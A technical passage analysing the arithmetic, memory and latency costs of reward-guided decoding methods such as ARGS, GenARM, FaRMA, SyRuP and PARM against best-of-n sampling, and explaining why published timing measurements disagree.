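The table also includes older methods for comparison. PPLM, which adjusts the language model's internal state with gradients, takes 4.0 times the compute of plain decoding at either model size. For every token, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the language model, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward ones, so the ratio doesn't fall as the language model grows. GeDi and DExperts each run two auxiliary models once per token instead of once per candidate, and take 1.9 and 3.0 times the compute of plain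 decoding for GPT-2 Large. The comparison with RAD isn't quite like for like, because the auxiliary models are GPT-2 Medium for GeDi and GPT-2 Large for DExperts, both larger than RAD's scorer.

### How many candidates to score

The scorer's arithmetic is proportional to k, so a large k is worth using only if it improves the results enough. Khanov and colleagues saw only slight differences between 10 and 40 candidates. Deng and Raffel compared 20 candidates with 50, and their results depend on the task. Going from 20 to 50 multiplies the scorer's arithmetic by two and a half.

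Toxicity was measured on the worst of 25 continuations of each prompt. At β = 50, it averaged 0.183 with either value of k, but the larger k made the text less fluent, raising perplexity (a measure of how unexpected another language model finds the text) from 13.1 to 17.6. In the sentiment test, where the task was to continue negative prompts positively, going from 20 to 50 candidates at the same β raised the success rate from 51% to 62%, but also raised perplexity from 22 to 34. A larger k seems mainly to let the scorer select less likely words. This helps when none of the likely words suit the task, but otherwise it mostly adds expense and makes the text less fluent.

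### Encoders that read in both directions

Some reward models cannot use a cache. Wu notes that developers typically build reward models on variants of either GPT or BERT. GPT is causal, but BERT is a bidirectional encoder, so each token also attends to the tokens after it. When the program appends "Yes" to a text, every earlier token attends to "Yes", which changes the earlier tokens' keys and values in every layer after the first. The cached values are then wrong, and the encoder has to process the entire text again for each candidate, which brings the total computation to the full kT².

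Rashid and colleagues trained a scorer on unfinished responses to fix the weakness in ARGS. For their main experiments, they built it on DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-type encoder. They estimated the added computation using RAD's formula with k = 10, and report an overhead of 4.3 times the language model's arithmetic for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B. Unlike Deng and Raffel's figures, these exclude the language model's own arithmetic, so the totals comparable to RAD's 3.4 are 5.3 and 1.47.

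The formula's larger error is that it counts only one new token per candidate, when DeBERTa has to reprocess the whole prompt and response each time. Once the prompt and response together reach 100 tokens, the overhead for Llama-2-7B is about 47 times the language model's own computation, not 0.47 times. A causal scorer of the same size would reduce the overhead to the published estimate.

### The memory for k branches

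Even a causal scorer has to track k versions of the text. Deng and Raffel list this as a limitation of RAD because memory grows in proportion to k, and tracking and copying the caches reduces throughput.

The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 131 KB of cache per token. If the scorer has the same dimensions, one copy of its cache takes 92 MB at 700 tokens, and ten copies take 0.9 GB, which fits easily in memory. At 32,000 tokens, ten copies take 42 GB. The parameters of the scorer and a language model of the same size take another 32 GB in total, and the language model's own cache takes 4 GB, so a single user nearly fills an 80 GB card.

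Most of this memory holds duplicates, because the ten texts differ only in their last token. As with the prompt in best-of-n, a program could store the common part once and add a 131 KB entry for each of the ten candidates. But this requires attention code that can use one stored cache for several candidates. It is easier to treat the candidates as a batch of ten separate texts, each with a full cache, and copy the chosen candidate's cache over the others after every step.

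### Completing the text before scoring it

With caching, scoring each candidate takes little compute, but a reward model trained only on full responses still has to score partial ones. A rollout avoids this by having a language model complete the response from each candidate before the reward model scores it.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, do this for every token. Their method needs a language model that somebody has already trained on human preferences, which they call the baseline model. One step goes as follows:

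1. The baseline model proposes k next tokens. The experiments use k = 10.
2. It continues the text from each of them, which produces k rollouts.
3. The reward model scores each completed text.
4. The program samples one of the k tokens, with probability proportional to the baseline model's own probability times exp(reward/α). The experiments set α, which controls the strength of the guidance, to 1.
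5. The program keeps that token, discards all the rollouts and starts again.

Each score estimates the value function V, but with the baseline model finishing the response. One rollout per candidate gives a noisy estimate, and drawing more would multiply the computation again. If the baseline model was trained for a different reward, the program also weights each score by how much more likely the rollout would be under a model trained for the new reward. That weight depends on the difference between the two rewards, so each rollout needs a second evaluation.

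If the language model extends each of k candidates with a rollout of h tokens, it generates about khT extra tokens for a response of T tokens. With k = 10 and an illustrative h = 20, it generates 200 extra tokens for each token the user receives, or 100,000 for a 500-token response. The published algorithm doesn't limit rollout length and generates the rest of the response each time. A rollout at step t then has about T − t tokens, so the total is about kT²/2, or 1.25 million tokens in this example.

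The table compares the variants for a 200-token prompt, a 500-token response, ten candidates per step and models of 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | Tokens the scorer processes | Extra tokens generated | Trillion FLOPs | Relative to unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided response | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Candidates scored with a cache | 5,200 | 0 | 82.6 | 8.4 |
| Candidates scored by rereading | 2,252,500 | 0 | 31,545 | 3,219 |
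| 20-token rollouts, scored with a cache | 105,200 | 100,000 | 2,883 | 294 |

Rollouts take fewer FLOPs than rereading, but they are harder to speed up. The ten rollouts can run together as a batch, but the 20 tokens within each must be generated one after another, and the next step can't begin until they are done. The response therefore needs about 10,000 language-model passes in sequence. At the A100's limit of 7 milliseconds per pass, they take 70 seconds, not counting scoring.

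Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors the rollouts, because the code for controlled decoding was unavailable and the version they tested lacked its trained token scorer. That scorer also reduces the compute needed to run controlled decoding, because the developer trains it only once. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the value of unfinished text anew at every token of every response, without learning a value function, although *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods as ways of learning one.

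## How can one pass score every possible next token?

In candidate-by-candidate scoring, the scorer outputs a single number per evaluation, so each of the k candidates needs its own evaluation and the cost depends on k. In one-pass scoring, the scorer processes only the text so far and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Language models already have the output layer that this requires. After the last layer, the network's state at the latest token is a vector h of a few thousand numbers. The output layer holds a vector e_v of the same length for each token v, and the score of v is the dot product h · e_v. A full-response reward model has a single vector in place of this layer, hence its single output. If the developer keeps the language model's layer instead, the same pass produces 32,000 scores or more. Once the program has chosen a token, the scorer processes that token and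 no other. The total is

cost = 2(P + R)(L + T)

or about 2T(P + R) when the prompt is short. The number k no longer appears. A program may still restrict its choice to the k likeliest tokens, but this doesn't affect the scorer's work. In the running example, with two 7-billion-parameter models, the response takes 19.6 trillion FLOPs, twice as many as without guidance. Scoring the candidates separately with a cache took 33.6 trillion for k = 3 and 82.6 trillion for k = 10. The scorer also needs one copy of its cache instead of k, which at 32,000 tokens means about 4 GB instead of the 42 GB for ten candidates.

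The larger output layer adds little to a large model. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes of two scorers built from the same LLaMA model: 6.607 billion parameters with one output and 6.738 billion with an output for each token. The difference is 2%, although the paper puts it at about 1%. The output layer matters more in a small model with a large vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its output layer has 263 million parameters and adds about 27% to the arithmetic of the other layers. Scoring a second candidate would still add much more.

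One-pass scoring restricts which scores are possible. The scores form a table with a row for every unfinished text and a column for every token. A candidate-by-candidate scorer can in principle put any value in any cell, because the candidate passes through all of its layers. A one-pass scorer computes each cell as h · e_v, so with a width of 4,096, every row is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 patterns. The table's rank is therefore at most 4,096, far below its 32,000 columns, so the scorer is called low-rank. This limit may do little harm in practice, because the frozen language model's own scores have it too, and a preference for polite words over rude ones needs very few patterns.

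In practice, both models must divide text into the same tokens, because the program adds their scores token by token. A scorer that evaluates candidates one at a time can first convert each candidate's text to its own tokens, with some loss of accuracy, but a one-pass scorer can't easily do this.

### GenARM: a second language model as the reward

GenARM uses a second language model, π_r, as the scorer and treats its log-probabilities as rewards. The reward of a whole response is their sum:

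r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1)

The training data are the same labelled pairs that an ordinary reward model needs, and the loss has the same Bradley-Terry form:

loss = −log σ(β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_w,t | x, y_w,1 … y_w,t−1) − β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_l,t | x, y_l,1 … y_l,t−1))

The constant β_r scales the difference between the two sums. At 0.05, the value in the paper's main experiment, the sums must differ by 20 for a predicted preference of 73%, which is a small difference per token over a few hundred tokens.

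The label applies only to the whole response, but the response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, so training has to distribute the reward over the tokens. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a scorer trained for harmlessness was given a question about how to deal with people who disagree. The scorer gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". Training took 12,162 seconds, 4% longer than for an ordinary reward model of the same size on the same data.

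During generation, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1) × π_r(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1)^(1/β)

In the earlier example, the frozen model gave "No" 50%, "Perhaps" 30% and "Yes" 20%. Suppose the scorer gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. With β = 1, multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, and dividing by their sum gives guided probabilities of 19%, 35% and 46%. With β = 0.5, the scorer's probabilities are squared before multiplying, and "Yes" rises to 69%.

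The loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model itself on preference pairs. DPO measures each log-probability relative to a reference model, usually the model before training. GenARM's loss contains no reference model, so a developer can train one scorer and use it with several language models. Xu and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter scorer to guide models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from the same family. By the formula above, the scorer doubles the arithmetic for the smallest model and adds 10% for the largest.

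### What the GenARM proof covers

Requiring the reward to be a sum of log-probabilities might seem to rule out some rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that nothing relevant is lost. The proof starts from the fact that only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Adding an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor π_target. So take any reward r and subtract the logarithm of Σ_z exp r(x, z), where the sum runs over all possible responses z. The result is

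r̂(x, y) = log [exp r(x, y) / Σ_z exp r(x, z)]

The fraction is positive and sums to one over all responses, so it is a probability distribution. Like any distribution over strings of tokens, it can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, which are what a language model outputs. The new reward r̂ therefore has the required form and leads to the same target as r. For example, if a prompt had only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the new rewards would be −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are the logarithms of 9%, 24% and 67% and are still 1 apart.

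The theorem concerns the rewards that the scorer can represent. It doesn't guarantee that sampling one token at a time produces the target distribution for whole responses, as a two-token example shows. Suppose the scorer gives "Yes" and "No" 50% each as the first token. After "Yes" it gives "clearly" 90% and "sadly" 10%, and after "No" it gives "clearly" 10% and "sadly" 90%. The frozen model also starts with "Yes" or "No" half the time each, but always writes "clearly" next. With β = 1, the target gives "Yes, clearly" 90% and "No, clearly" 10%. The sampling rule instead produces each response 50% of the time, because it picks "Yes" and "No" equally often and the second token is always "clearly".

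The error arises because the scorer's probability for "No" includes the good continuation "sadly", which the frozen model never generates. Another scorer could correct for this, but it would have to account for what the frozen model tends to generate. GenARM's loss leaves out the frozen model, so one scorer can guide several models, but its guidance is approximate for each of them.

### FaRMA: a prefix is worth its best next token

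*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same output layer but trains it differently. Its scorer, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), outputs a value V for the response with each possible next token appended. The program adds λV to the frozen model's log-probabilities, as in ordinary token-level guidance, and samples from the k tokens with the highest totals.

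Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual preference loss on complete responses:

loss A = −log σ(V(y_w | x) − V(y_l | x))

Here the value of a complete response is the scorer's output for its last token. The second loss deals with unfinished text:

loss B = ½ [V(y₁ … y_i | x) − max_v V(y₁ … y_i, v | x)]²

Loss B is zero when the value of a prefix equals the value of that prefix with its best next token. Suppose the scorer gives "Yes" a value of 0.5, and the highest value it gives any two-token text that begins with "Yes" is 0.9. Loss B is then 0.08, and training moves the 0.5 towards 0.9. If this equality holds at every step, the value of a prefix also equals the value of its best two-token extension, its best three-token extension and so on, up to the reward of the best complete response that begins with it.

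This is Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Loss B needs no preference labels. Rashid and colleagues took its prefixes from the preferred responses in the data. For a summarisation task, they alternated between the two losses five times, using 8,000 examples for each loss each time.

The maximum in loss B ranges over the whole vocabulary, so FaRMA needs a vocabulary-wide output. The scorer for the summarisation task was Llama 3.2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With a single-number output, finding the maximum for one prefix would take 128,256 evaluations, and the 40,000 prefixes would take more than five billion. With a vocabulary-wide output, one forward pass over the prefix gives both terms of the loss. The output at the second-to-last token contains the value of the prefix, and the output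 at the last token contains the values of all its one-token extensions. FaRMA took 15 to 30% less time to train than the ordinary reward model on three datasets, with the same number and type of GPUs.

In controlled decoding, V is the average reward over the frozen model's continuations, whereas FaRMA's V is meant to be the maximum. If a prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, the average is 0, but FaRMA should learn a value of 6. Rashid and colleagues prove that under ideal training, which assumes unlimited data, no prefix scores higher than the prefixes of the best response. Real data contain only one or a few continuations for most prefixes, so nearly all the values that enter the maximum are guesses about tokens that never followed that prefix in the data. The maximum tends to select guesses that are too high, which is a known problem when Q-learning uses a fixed dataset.

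GenARM is less prone to this problem because its loss contains no maximum and because its scorer's probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others. But its scores only compare tokens at the same step. FaRMA's values are on the scale of the final reward, so they can also indicate how well a response is going.

### One call per token or ten?

Published counts of scorer calls for controlled decoding differ by a factor of ten. Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token. Rashid and colleagues ran the method with k = 10 and report an average of 602.60 scorer calls and 60.26 language-model calls per summary, or ten scorer calls per token. For FaRMA, they report 53.27 calls of each kind, or one scorer call per token.

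The rule for choosing a token works with either kind of output layer, so it doesn't determine the number of calls. Rashid and colleagues explicitly assume a single-number output, so ten calls is correct for the version they tested. A vocabulary-wide scorer needs only one. One would also be correct for a single-number scorer if a batch of ten texts counted as one call, but the batch would still require the arithmetic of ten calls.

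Training for controlled decoding doesn't require the scorer to output a single number. A scorer with one output for each token in the vocabulary can learn from the same prefixes and final rewards, with the error computed only on the output for the token that actually came next. The same change would work for RAD, Deng and Raffel's scorer. The tenfold computation therefore comes from the single-number output layer rather than from controlled decoding itself.

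### A small head instead of a second model

Even with one pass per token, GenARM and FaRMA run a complete second network. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, replace it with a small module, or head, that uses the frozen model's own internal states. Its purpose is to make a model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. At each step it works as follows:

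1. The language model processes the latest token as usual, which gives the state h.
2. The head compares h with the stored states of the system prompt, using attention, to extract the instructions that matter at this point.
3. A two-layer network combines the result with h into a new vector z.
4. The reward for a candidate token v is z · e_v, where e_v comes from the language model's own output layer.

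Training changes only the head. It uses about 65,000 preference pairs and a Bradley-Terry loss on the average reward per token, so length alone doesn't raise a response's reward. The program scores only the ten most likely tokens, which takes ten dot products. A program that samples from a short list could save the same work in GenARM or FaRMA by computing only the output-layer rows for the tokens on that list.

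SyRuP adds a second signal, which needs no training. It also runs the language model with a neutral system prompt and measures how much the real prompt raised or lowered each token's score. This requires an additional forward pass per token. Kim and colleagues measured each part separately on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Another language model scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Peak memory, GB | Quality |
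|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 24.4 | 2.9 | 3.25 |
| Reward head alone | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.43 |
| Neutral-prompt comparison alone | 49.1 | 3.0 | 3.68 |
| Both (SyRuP) | 53.0 | 3.1 | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 68.2 | 6.4 | 3.74 |

The head adds about 4% to the latency of plain decoding and 0.2 GB to its memory, whereas GenARM more than doubles both. But on its own the head achieves only about a quarter of SyRuP's improvement over plain decoding, and GenARM scores well above it. The complete SyRuP method beats GenARM on quality, speed and memory, but it takes more than twice as long as plain decoding, and nearly all of the extra time goes to running the language model a second time. A one-pass reward signal can therefore add very little latency and memory if it reuses computation the language model has already done, but the measurements don't show that a tiny head can replace a full scorer.

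KV-PRM similarly saves work by reusing the language model's cache. A head of this kind works only with the model whose states it was trained on, and Kim and colleagues trained a separate one for each of their language models. The operator also needs those internal states, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally provide.

### Several objectives at once

Developers often want to balance several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and to let each user set the balance. GenARM handles this with one scorer per objective. For m objectives with weights α₁ to α_m, the sampling rule becomes

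π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1) × Π_i π_r,i(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1)^(α_i/β)

Changing the weights requires no training, but every scorer runs at every token, so the compute rises to 2(P + mR)(L + T). With three 7-billion-parameter scorers, the running example takes 39.2 trillion FLOPs, four times as many as without guidance. A single scorer for all three objectives would halve that.

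Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train such a scorer. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves each weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are all that training adjusts. PARM places a small matrix W between them, part of which depends on the user's weights:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s × B W(α) A

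where s is a fixed scale. In the experiments W consists of two 4-by-4 blocks, one shared by all users and one that a linear layer computes from α. Each training step draws random weights α and minimises the sum of α_i times the GenARM loss for objective i. When a user sets the weights, the program computes θ(α) once and then runs a single scorer of ordinary size.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that separate parts for separate objectives can interfere with one another. Their scorer uses the same LoRA-type correction for every objective, then multiplies each number in a layer's output by one value and adds another. Both values depend on vectors that represent written descriptions of the objectives, averaged using the user's weights. The program can build these adjustments into the scorer's parameters before it starts writing, so they add no computation per token.

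PARM can cut only the scorers' share of GenARM's inference time by a factor of m, although Lin and colleagues describe it as m times faster at inference. In their test, with three objectives and 1.1-billion-parameter scorers guiding a 7-billion-parameter model, generating 512 tokens took 48.39 seconds with GenARM and 38.96 seconds with PARM. GenARM took 1.24 times as long, close to the 1.28 expected from the parameter counts.

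Xie and colleagues found a bigger difference with 7-billion-parameter scorers and a 13-billion-parameter language model. Generating 128 tokens took 18.61 seconds with GenARM and 8.69 with either PARM or UniARM, a ratio of 2.1, compared with the 1.7 expected from the parameter counts. If the total time is the sum of the models' times, each scorer took 5.0 seconds and the language model took 3.7, even though the language model is almost twice as large. Something other than size must then have slowed the scorers, so part of the measured time saving may come from the software.

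Better software could also narrow the gap by making GenARM faster. In both tests, the three GenARM scorers are LoRA corrections to the same underlying model. A program could keep one copy of that model in memory and run the three scorers as a batch, fetching the model's parameters once per token instead of three times. GenARM would still do three times as much arithmetic as a shared scorer, but arithmetic doesn't limit speed at this batch size.

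Both papers report better trade-offs between the objectives with a shared scorer than with separate ones. However, a shared scorer requires more training when the objectives change. To add a fourth objective to GenARM, a developer trains one more scorer and leaves the other three unchanged, whereas PARM and UniARM would need further training on all four objectives.

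## Which way costs less, and why do published measurements disagree?

A single example is enough to rank best-of-n sampling and the different kinds of token-level guidance by arithmetic. Suppose the language model and the scorer have 8 billion parameters each, the response has 500 tokens, best-of-n draws 16 candidates, and candidate-by-candidate scoring considers the 10 likeliest tokens at each step. Leaving out the prompt, the totals are:

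| Method | Formula | Trillion FLOPs | Relative to plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 2PT | 8 | 1 |
| One-pass scoring | 2T(P + R) | 16 | 2 |
| Candidate-by-candidate scoring with a cache | 2T(P + kR) | 88 | 11 |
| Best-of-16 | 2nT(P + R) | 256 | 32 |
| Candidate-by-candidate scoring by rereading | 2PT + kRT(T + 1) | 20,048 | 2,506 |

Token-level guidance takes more arithmetic than best-of-16 in some rows of this table and less in others. The difference depends mostly on the scorer's output layer and on whether the program keeps a cache.

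### The break-even number of candidates

Best-of-n and cached candidate-by-candidate scoring take the same arithmetic when 2nT(P + R) = 2T(P + kR). Dividing both sides by 2T(P + R) gives the break-even number of candidates:

n = (P + kR) / (P + R)

In the example, the break-even is 88/16 = 5.5, so best-of-5 takes less arithmetic than scoring ten tokens per step, and best-of-6 takes more. If a 7-billion-parameter scorer guides a 70-billion-parameter model, the break-even falls to 140/77 = 1.8, and even best-of-2 takes more. Every discarded response wastes a lot of arithmetic when the language model is large, while a small scorer can check ten tokens with relatively little. The break-even always lies between 1 and k, near 1 for a tiny scorer and near k for a scorer much larger than the language model.

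For one-pass scoring, k in the formula is 1, so the break-even is one candidate regardless of the models' sizes. Best-of-n therefore takes exactly n times as much arithmetic as one-pass scoring if the reward model and the scorer are the same size. Rereading the text multiplies k by (T + 1)/2, which raises the break-even in the example to 1,253 candidates.

The formula assumes that both methods use a scorer of the same size, but a developer may use a large reward model for best-of-n and a small scorer for guidance. If the reward model has 8 billion parameters and the scorer has 1 billion, the break-even is (8 + 10)/16 ≈ 1.1.

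Leaving out the prompt doesn't change the comparison if each model processes it only once, because it then adds the same amount to both methods. If the reward model processes the prompt again with every finished candidate, best-of-n becomes less attractive. An 8,000-token prompt lowers the break-even in the example from 5.5 to 1.5.

### Waiting time on an idle GPU

When a single user runs a request on an otherwise idle machine, the delay comes mainly from reading memory, which can reverse the ranking of the two methods. This example assumes a GPU that reads 3.35 TB per second from memory and performs 500 trillion FLOPs per second when it scores finished text. It also assumes that both models fit on the GPU at two bytes per parameter, the cache takes 131 KB per token, every candidate has exactly 500 tokens, and the software adds no delays.

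Best-of-16 performs sixteen times as much arithmetic as one-pass guidance but takes little more than half as long. Reading one model's 16 GB of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds. Best-of-16 needs 500 passes through the language model, each of which adds a token to all sixteen candidates. Reading the candidates' caches adds about 3%, so generation takes 2.5 seconds. Scoring takes another 0.26 seconds, for a total of about 2.7. One-pass guidance needs 500 passes through the language model and 500 through the scorer, which take about 4.8 seconds.

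| Method | Trillion FLOPs | Seconds until the response is complete | When text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 8 | 2.4 | At once |
| Best-of-16 in one batch | 256 | 2.7 | After 2.7 seconds |
| One-pass scoring | 16 | 4.8 | At once |
| Candidate-by-candidate scoring with a cache | 88 | 4.8 | At once |
| Candidate-by-candidate scoring by rereading | 20,048 | 42 | At once |

One-pass scoring and cached candidate-by-candidate scoring take about the same time because, with a cache, the wait hardly depends on k.

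Guidance is still more comfortable for a person reading along, because it shows text immediately and produces about 100 tokens per second. A program that needs the complete response, such as one that runs generated code, gets it sooner from best-of-16.

The assumption of equal lengths favours best-of-n. If the longest of the sixteen candidates has 765 tokens, as in the earlier example of varying lengths, best-of-16 takes about 4 seconds instead of 2.7. Guidance requires reading the scorer's parameters at every step, so a smaller scorer makes it faster. It finishes before best-of-16 if the scorer is smaller than about two thirds the size of the language model. With a 70-billion-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, guidance takes about 10% longer than plain decoding, consistent with the overhead He and colleagues report.

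With a second GPU, a one-pass scorer can run at the same time as the language model, because it needs only the text so far. The response then takes about 2.4 seconds plus the time to exchange scores. A candidate-by-candidate scorer has to wait until the language model has proposed its candidates. Best-of-16 can also use a second GPU if the operator splits each model's parameters across both GPUs.

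### The same comparison with more users

Best-of-16 relies on idle GPU capacity for its speed, and each additional user takes up some of that capacity. Suppose several users send requests at the same moment, and the GPU can also sustain 500 trillion FLOPs per second when generating text in large batches. With seven users, best-of-16 and one-pass guidance both take about 4.8 seconds. With thirty users, best-of-16 has to generate 480 candidates together. Generating them takes about 7.7 seconds and scoring them takes about the same, so users wait about 15 seconds, compared with 5 for guidance.

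When there are enough requests that arithmetic is the only limit, the GPU can complete at most 31 guided responses per second, but only two with best-of-16. The FLOP counts differ by the same factor of sixteen. Best-of-n can lose its advantage even earlier if memory is limited, because sixteen candidates need sixteen caches, while one-pass guidance needs one per model.

These estimates leave out software delays, which can be larger than the differences between the methods. Published measurements include these delays and often contradict one another.

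### GenARM's timings and comparisons

Xu and colleagues timed four guidance methods, GenARM, ARGS, Transfer Q* and CARDS, on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. The language model and the reward model had 7 billion parameters each, and each method generated 128 tokens. CARDS writes a response in short segments and resamples any segment that the reward model scores too low.

A separate comparison used 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each method against the same language model trained with DPO, and some judgements were ties.

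| Method | Seconds for 128 tokens | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ARGS | 7.74 | 24.4% | 70.7% |
| CARDS | 87.09 | 37.9% | 54.0% |
| Transfer Q* | 130.53 | 31.0% | 63.6% |

GenARM's lead of three percentage points over DPO is well within sampling error for 300 prompts, so the two were about equally good. GenARM beat the other guidance methods by wider margins in direct comparisons, winning 65% to 26% against ARGS, 66% to 28% against Transfer Q* and 55% to 40% against CARDS.

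GenARM and ARGS took nearly the same time, which fits the estimate for an idle GPU. Both run the language model and the scorer once per step, and the nine extra tokens that ARGS scores add little time. GenARM took 57 milliseconds per token, or about 28 milliseconds per pass if the two models are equally fast.

Xu and colleagues ran a version of Transfer Q* that stops each of the ten rollouts after 20 tokens, and it took about a second per token. Twenty passes at 28 milliseconds take 0.57 seconds, and scoring the ten rollouts takes part of the rest. The program must have run the rollouts as a batch, because generating them one after another would alone have taken 5.7 seconds per token. Stopping early also means that the reward model still judged unfinished text, which may be one reason the method did poorly against DPO.

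Xu and colleagues also used GenARM to guide Alpaca-7B with separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness, weighted in various ways. GPT-4 judged the responses to 500 prompts. GenARM achieved better combinations of the two qualities than Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models, and did about as well as reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for each weighting.

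### FaRMA's timings and rewards

Rashid and colleagues found a much bigger difference between one-pass scoring and ARGS. They tested their one-pass scorer, FaRMA, on two main tasks. In the TL;DR task, a version of Llama 3.2 1B summarised Reddit posts. In the HH task, a version of Pythia 2.8B answered prompts from HH-RLHF. The scorer was as large as the language model in both tasks. They also tested controlled decoding, PARGS (the earlier method with a scorer trained on unfinished responses), and language models trained with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

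The table gives average rewards with their standard errors and the total time for 100 summaries or 50 dialogue responses. The rewards come from a full-response reward model, not from FaRMA's own scorer.

| Method | TL;DR reward | TL;DR minutes | HH reward | HH minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
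| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

FaRMA was about six times as fast as ARGS on summaries and five times as fast on dialogue, where its responses were also 25% longer. It took two and a half times as long as plain sampling, close to the factor of two expected from the parameter counts.

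The methods differ less clearly in reward. CARDS scored higher than FaRMA on HH, but the difference of 0.12 is smaller than either standard error. On TL;DR, FaRMA's lead over CARDS is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it could also be due to chance. Its lead over ARGS there is harder to attribute to chance.

With a scorer half the size of the language model, FaRMA's time on HH fell from 5 minutes to 3, but its reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41, the same as for ARGS. That drop in reward eliminated most of FaRMA's improvement over plain sampling.

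A third test used the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and 50 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data. Plain sampling took 5 minutes, FaRMA 11 and ARGS 48. Their rewards were −1.62, −1.20 and −1.35, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.3, so the ranking by reward is uncertain. ARGS took 4.4 times as long as one-pass scoring in this test, but only 1.06 times as long in the GenARM test, which used models of about the same size. Model size therefore can't explain the disagreement.

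### Why ARGS is fast in one paper and slow in the other

Rashid and colleagues report call counts that help explain the difference. The last column of the table shows the time per summary divided by the number of calls.

| Method | Language-model calls | Scorer calls | Seconds per summary | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 59.7 | 596.9 | 19.2 | 29 |
| PARGS | 58.4 | 583.9 | 18.6 | 29 |
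| Controlled decoding | 60.3 | 602.6 | 17.4 | 26 |
| CARDS | 305.3 | 32.8 | 10.2 | 30 |
| FaRMA | 53.3 | 53.3 | 3.0 | 28 |

The time per call is nearly the same for all five methods, as one would expect if the program made the calls one at a time. For example, ARGS made 6.2 times as many calls as FaRMA and took 6.4 times as long. If the program had run the ten candidates at each step as a batch, ARGS would have needed about 120 passes instead of 657 and should have finished in three or four seconds.

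The paper doesn't state whether the candidates ran as a batch, so this explanation is an inference. But it fits Rashid and colleagues' description of the scorer calls as an "inner loop" within decoding. On HH, the time per call varies more, from 33 to 55 milliseconds, but is still far too long for ten candidates to have shared one ordinary pass at each step.

By contrast, the default ARGS program must have scored the candidates as a batch when Xu and colleagues ran it for the GenARM test. Eleven separate passes per token at 28 milliseconds each would have taken about 40 seconds for 128 tokens, but the measured time was 7.74 seconds.

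The program must also have kept the scorer's cache. Without it, the scorer would have processed 82,560 tokens for a 128-token response, even with no prompt, and needed about 1,090 trillion FLOPs. Assuming this card peaks at 155 trillion FLOPs per second, scoring alone would have taken 7 seconds. The language model's passes would have added 3 to 4 seconds, and a real prompt would have added more. The original ARGS paper reports a measured slowdown by a factor of 1.9, which also suggests that the program batches and caches.

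It is harder to tell whether the program in the FaRMA test kept a cache, because a 1-billion-parameter scorer can reread a few hundred tokens so quickly that fixed delays would hide most of the extra work. These delays were large. An A100, one of the two types of GPU that Rashid and colleagues used, takes about 1.2 milliseconds to read the model's parameters, but each call took about 28 milliseconds, as long as a pass through the 7-billion-parameter models in the GenARM test. The FaRMA measurements therefore reflect the number of separate calls more than the amount of computation in each one.

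Both papers support one-pass scoring, but to different degrees. If a program already batches and caches, switching from ARGS to a one-pass scorer will save hardly any waiting time on an idle GPU. The switch still saves arithmetic, which matters when many users share the machine. The one-pass scorers also gave better responses in both papers. If a program scores candidates one after another, changing the program instead of the scorer could provide most of the speedup.

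### Why CARDS changes places with ARGS

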